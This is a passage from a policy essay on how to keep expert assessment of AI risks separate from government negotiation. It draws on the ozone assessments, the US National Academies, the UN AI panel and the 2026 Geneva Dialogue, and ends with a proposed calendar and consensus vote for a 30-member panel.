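| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The company's public reports, METR's reviews and its statements about redactions | Whether METR draws a different conclusion from the company |

The EU code is the closest match to the climate case. A reader can list the edits to its risk categories, look for the same wording in letters from companies and campaigners, and read the drafters' reasons. But many requests came through meetings and surveys, and a company that asked for a change in a workshop may have left no written wording to compare.

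Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* can compare claims about the same risk across successive editions. *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports* (Warin and Bisson, 2026) offers a method for doing this with long climate reports. Warin and Bisson find that carbon removal was almost absent from the early assessments and that the latest one treats it as necessary but limited.

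Evidence on AI changes quickly, so most differences between editions probably don't come from bargaining. A change would be suspicious if a claim became weaker while the studies cited for it became more numerous and more alarming, or stronger while they became more reassuring. It also helps to check whether the report still covers the subject, since the 2026 edition dropped several topics.

Critics who say the UN panel's report smooths over disagreement have no drafts to check. They could instead compare the report's wording with the probabilities that members have given in their own papers, talks and survey responses. A mismatch would suggest that the report left out a disagreement, but it wouldn't show that anyone bargained over the wording.

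Readers can also ask for the missing documents. Part of the safety report's secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute, which belongs to a government department, so Britain's freedom of information law covers the records it holds. The department could refuse to release comments if that would harm relations with other countries. It would find it harder to use that reason to refuse a request for the number of comments from each type of reviewer and how many led to changes.

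## Choosing a procedure that keeps assessment and negotiation apart

A commissioner has to compare whole procedures, because a safeguard at one stage of an assessment achieves little if another stage undoes it. For example, governments can delete a result that came from experts' honest private estimates. Even if scientists control every word of a report, its sponsor may have chosen the one question with a convenient answer.

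Two long-running procedures give governments no say in an assessment's wording. One is used for the ozone layer assessments under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals such as CFCs. The other is used by the US National Academies, a private non-profit that advises the American government under a congressional charter.

| | Ozone science panel | National Academies |
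|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The treaty's member governments, in broad terms | The sponsor, often a federal agency, agrees a written task with the Academies |
| Who writes | Scientists whom the panel's co-chairs recruit | A committee of unpaid experts whom the Academies appoint |
| Who reviews | Other scientists, first in writing and then at a meeting with the authors | Outside experts, whose names the committee learns only at the end |
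| Who can block the text | No government | The Academies themselves, but not the sponsor |

### The ozone assessments

Three panels report to the treaty's members every four years, one on the science, one on the environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. The science panel's authors and reviewers finalize their executive summary at their own meeting, where nobody represents a government.

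In 2018 the science panel reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that every country should have stopped making by 2010, and said that emissions from eastern Asia had increased. Governments in that region would have had reason to ask for a vaguer sentence, and under line-by-line approval they could have withheld approval until they got one. Other researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

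Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) compare six environmental regimes in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*. They find that ozone is the only global one where decisions followed the scientific advice, and they credit that advice with helping to strengthen the treaty's rules. Companies responded to independent science too. In March 1988, a separate international panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning and that CFCs were probably largely to blame. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them.

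The procedure still allows some interested parties to take part in the drafting, and experts from companies that made or used the chemicals have helped to write the technology reports. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that their knowledge of substitutes was crucial to the treaty's success. Some of them also stood to gain, since a company with a substitute to sell benefits when the experts report that the old chemical can be eliminated.

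### The National Academies

American law bars federal agencies from using a National Academies committee's advice if an agency managed or controlled the committee. The Academies publish the names of proposed members and invite comments on them. The committee must answer its reviewers' comments in writing, and members who disagree with the report can add a dissent. Sponsors cannot suggest changes to the report. But the reviewers' comments and the replies stay confidential, so readers have to trust that the exchange was thorough.

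In May 2001 the White House asked the Academies about climate science, including whether the IPCC's latest summary matched its underlying report. Eleven scientists answered in about a month, including James Hansen, who had warned Congress about warming in 1988, and Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic. The group found that the summary put less emphasis than the full report on the reasons for uncertainty, and more on the areas of greatest concern. They attributed this to scientists and policymakers working on the text together, but American authors of the report told them that most of the resulting changes had little effect. An outside check this quick is well worth copying.

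President Bush cited the Academies' report that June and still rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Lindzen wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the press had misrepresented the report. Carefully separating assessment from negotiation had produced a text that both Hansen and Lindzen could sign, but it did not settle the policy or stop arguments about what the text meant.

Sponsors who are kept away from drafts may still have influence in other ways. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the Academies had received about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, who owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, during years when the Academies were also advising the government on pain and opioids. Most studies also take far longer than the 2001 one, often well over a year, and that is a serious drawback for a subject like AI.

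### One document for findings, another for decisions

In a two-document design, experts issue the findings in their own name, and governments then negotiate a separate text on what to do. A government that dislikes a measure can oppose it without disputing the experts' probability estimates.

The ozone treaty works this way. Its members meet every year and can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990, a year after the panels' first reports, they replaced a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000.

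Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar division for AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One body would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, and another would set safety standards. Ho and colleagues named politicisation as a main challenge for the consensus-building body.

### What happened in Geneva

The UN has set up a panel for assessment and a separate forum for negotiation. The AI panel makes no recommendations. At the launch of its report on 1 July 2026, Maria Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", according to the United Nations transcript. She meant the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July.

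The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance prescribed very little. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, but the meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Such a summary describes the discussion and does not commit the participants to anything. The Estonian chair had said at the opening that the aim was "not to eliminate differences" but to understand them better.

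As UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them, the chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
- the divides between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation

"Safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes but is not among the four areas of convergence. None of those areas mentions control over AI agents, although the panel warns in its executive summary that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

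Governments' priorities may explain part of this. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group in the preparatory consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If governments had negotiated the panel's report, these preferences might have led them to cut the warning about control from its summary. Because there were two documents, the warning stayed in the first, and readers can see that the second has no equivalent.

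Some lobbying also targeted the second document, as the design intends. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request that the chairs include red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that use lethal force. This request concerns policy, and the chairs could decline it without changing any finding.

The arrangement still has weaknesses. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants found the Geneva talks abstract. Governments also had the panel's report for only five days before the talks, including a weekend, which is too little time for a ministry to work out what a finding means for its own laws.

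The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI strays towards policy in places in its report. It writes that realising AI's benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance", and that some opportunities need dedicated investments and policies. Many readers will agree, but a government that opposes regulation can fairly object that these statements are partly recommendations.

The panel also promises to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account. This is sensible if it means taking up questions that governments raise. But if the panel gave more weight to findings on which governments had converged, bargaining over the second document would influence the first. A sentence in the panel's working rules could prohibit this.

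A better test will come on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the United Nations holds the second Dialogue in New York. Under Resolution 79/325, the chairs of that meeting are to consult governments on common understandings about priorities, so there may be a text to negotiate. Governments have not yet mandated another Dialogue after that, but the panel's members serve for three years. If the Dialogue lapses, the panel's report will be the only text left for governments that want one to bargain over.

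### The case against full separation

Some scholars doubt that anyone can separate science from policy so neatly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the expert committees that advise American regulators. They work on what she calls regulatory science, where officials need an answer before researchers have settled the question. For example, experts may have to decide how far tumours in rats predict cancer in people. The data do not settle this, and the choice affects which products stay on sale. Jasanoff argues that experts and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and that advice tends to work better when they can negotiate this boundary than when either side insists on a strict one.

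AI panels face choices that the data leave open, such as how far a laboratory test with novices predicts what real attackers could do. An influential 1983 report from the National Academies' research arm recommended that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate institution. It also recommended written guidelines for choices that the data leave open. Governments can reasonably help write such guidelines, provided they finish before anyone has seen the results.

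In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues find that scientific advice is more likely to influence decisions if people regard it as credible, relevant and legitimate. It is credible if the evidence is sound, relevant if it answers a question that decision-makers have, and legitimate if the process treated people's differing values and interests fairly. Efforts to improve one of these often damage another. Line-by-line approval may make a summary more legitimate to governments but less credible to scientists. If a panel never talks to officials, its advice may be more credible to scientists but less legitimate to governments.

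Legitimacy also depends on who is judging. Bommasani (2025), who argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that a leading AI conference should organise scientific agreement, considers a process legitimate if it reflects expertise and is easy for scientists to join. A process could meet both criteria and still look to a ministry in Nairobi like a conversation among rich countries. Andresen and colleagues report that governments in the global South often see "autonomous" science as science by the North, for the North, and therefore want political control near the end of the process. They conclude that highly contested subjects require some political control. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, warns in his Council on Foreign Relations article that completely isolating the science can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

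These are strong reasons to give governments a say in the questions, the membership and the second document, but much weaker reasons to let them edit the answers. If a ministry fears that a report will ignore its country, it needs the authors to ask the right question and include people who know the local evidence, and a veto over the wording does not secure either.

Working closely with government doesn't guarantee attention either. American federal agencies spent about $500 million on their own acid rain research programme through the 1980s. Congress passed its main acid rain law in 1990, before the programme's final assessment was published.

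### How far the ozone record helps

The ozone treaty looks like a good answer to the worry that governments ignore what they did not help to write. But Andresen and colleagues describe ozone depletion as a "benign" problem. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund helped to pay their costs. Comparing it with three other global problems, as they stood in 2018, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the procedure:

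| Problem | Governments' control over the science | Did governments act on it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Little | Yes | Few producers and ready substitutes |
| Climate | They approve the summary | In part, but emissions kept rising | Affects energy, trade and development |
| Biodiversity | They approve the summary, as for climate | Mostly not | Strong economic conflicts |
| Whaling | A separate scientific committee advises them | The majority rejected its advice on catches | A dispute over values |

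Government approval did not lead to enough action on climate or biodiversity, and a separate scientific committee did not produce agreement on whaling. Andresen and colleagues observe that governments give scientists more autonomy when there is less political conflict, so in the ozone case low conflict may have produced both the independent panels and the strong treaty. They conclude that institutional design matters but is "seldom decisive".

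AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies in two countries build almost all the leading models. It differs in most other ways, including that powerful AI models have no cheap substitute and governments want the technology for its own sake. A commissioner should therefore not expect separating assessment from negotiation to produce an AI treaty, but can expect it to produce findings that nobody has weakened in bargaining. Giving up accuracy in the hope of getting governments to act is a poor choice, since no procedure reliably does so.

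### A design for a panel of 30

Suppose several governments want an assessment of AI risks in 2027 and recruit 30 experts, three of whom work for AI companies. The panel has 20 questions to answer and could follow this calendar:

| Dates in 2027 | Step | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The commissioner publishes the questions, definitions, later dates and rules for disagreement | Nobody can bargain over these once findings exist | Some governments may refuse to commit so early |
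| 1–12 February | Members answer alone | A record of what they thought before hearing each other | About five hours each, at 15 minutes a question |
| 15 February–26 March | Members exchange reasons and evidence | Fewer misreadings, and more people see the best studies | Six weeks, and some members can't share what their employers know |
| 5–16 April | Members answer alone again and explain any change | They can change their minds, or refuse to, without an audience | Some disputes stay open |
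| 19 April–4 June | Authors draft the report around the full spread of answers | Readers see the disagreement | The report has no simple headline |
| 7–25 June | Governments, companies and others comment | Corrections from people who know the systems | Small ministries may struggle to reply in three weeks |
| 28 June–23 July | Authors write replies, to be published with the report | Readers can see why the text changed | Four weeks, and reviewers may be less candid |
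| 26–30 July | Members vote privately on each finding and submit dissents | No member can block a finding | The report looks less united |
| 1 September | The panel publishes | Governments have almost ten weeks to study it | The evidence is already several months old |
| 8–12 November | Governments negotiate their own text | Bargaining has somewhere to go | Some governments may not sign, or may not come |

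One of the questions might be how likely it is that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause more than $10 billion in damage by the end of 2030. The answers could look like this:

| Estimate | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members in February | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Members in April | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The median has doubled, from 10% to 20%. Eight members changed their answers. Four cite evidence they had not seen before, two had misread the question, and two say they moved from 10% to 20% because most of the group seemed more worried than they were. If those last two had stayed at 10%, the median would still be 10%, so a headline that experts had doubled their estimate would depend on two people who deferred to the others.

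The authors should print both rows and the reasons for the changes. They could then write that 14 members put the chance at 10% or less and 16 put it at 20% or more, and explain what divides them. Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts and that AI risk modelling has no agreed state of the art, so a single figure would look more precise than it is. The authors should not report the three company employees' results separately, because colleagues could guess who said what.

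Each finding should also carry a label showing how much of its evidence comes from AI developers. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for warning about developers' assessments of their own systems while relying heavily on developers' evidence. A label would let readers discount that evidence, though it would not make the evidence better.

For the vote in July, the panel could treat a finding as consensus if at least 24 of the 30 members accept it. If 26 accept a finding about software flaws, the report would list it as consensus, with the four objectors' reasons beneath it. If only 19 accept another finding, the report would list it as unresolved.

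In November, governments might agree that software companies should fix critical flaws within 14 days. They should cite the panel's findings by number instead of restating them, because a paraphrase would let delegates renegotiate the wording. A government that thinks the panel is wrong can say so in its own name. If only 20 of 60 governments sign, the measure has less force, but the panel's estimates don't change.

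Separating assessment from negotiation reduces government support for the report. A government that expected a say over the findings may withhold money or staff, and one that never had to defend a sentence in public may find the report easier to forget. The organisers can regain some of that support by inviting all governments to suggest questions in the autumn before the panel starts, and by holding briefings in September for countries with few AI specialists.

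### Which steps have experimental support

The steps from February to April have the best support, which comes from the Great Barrier Reef test and most of the Delphi experiments. Applying those results to company scientists or campaigners relies partly on analogy, because these groups have more to gain from a particular answer. Experiments also support printing probabilities as numbers, but they do not show that readers make better decisions when they see a full spread.

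The later steps are based on experience in other fields. The IPCC replies publicly to comments, and American intelligence estimates include dissents beside the findings. Both practices leave a record that outsiders can check, but nobody has run the same assessment with and without them.

The separate government text has the least evidence behind it, because its main success is a single treaty on an unusually manageable problem. A commissioner could easily test part of the idea. Before the November meeting, they could send only the panel's report to a random half of the delegations, and send the other half the report and a draft list of possible measures. If the delegations that received the list disputed the findings more often, that would be evidence that talking about policy makes governments bargain over facts.
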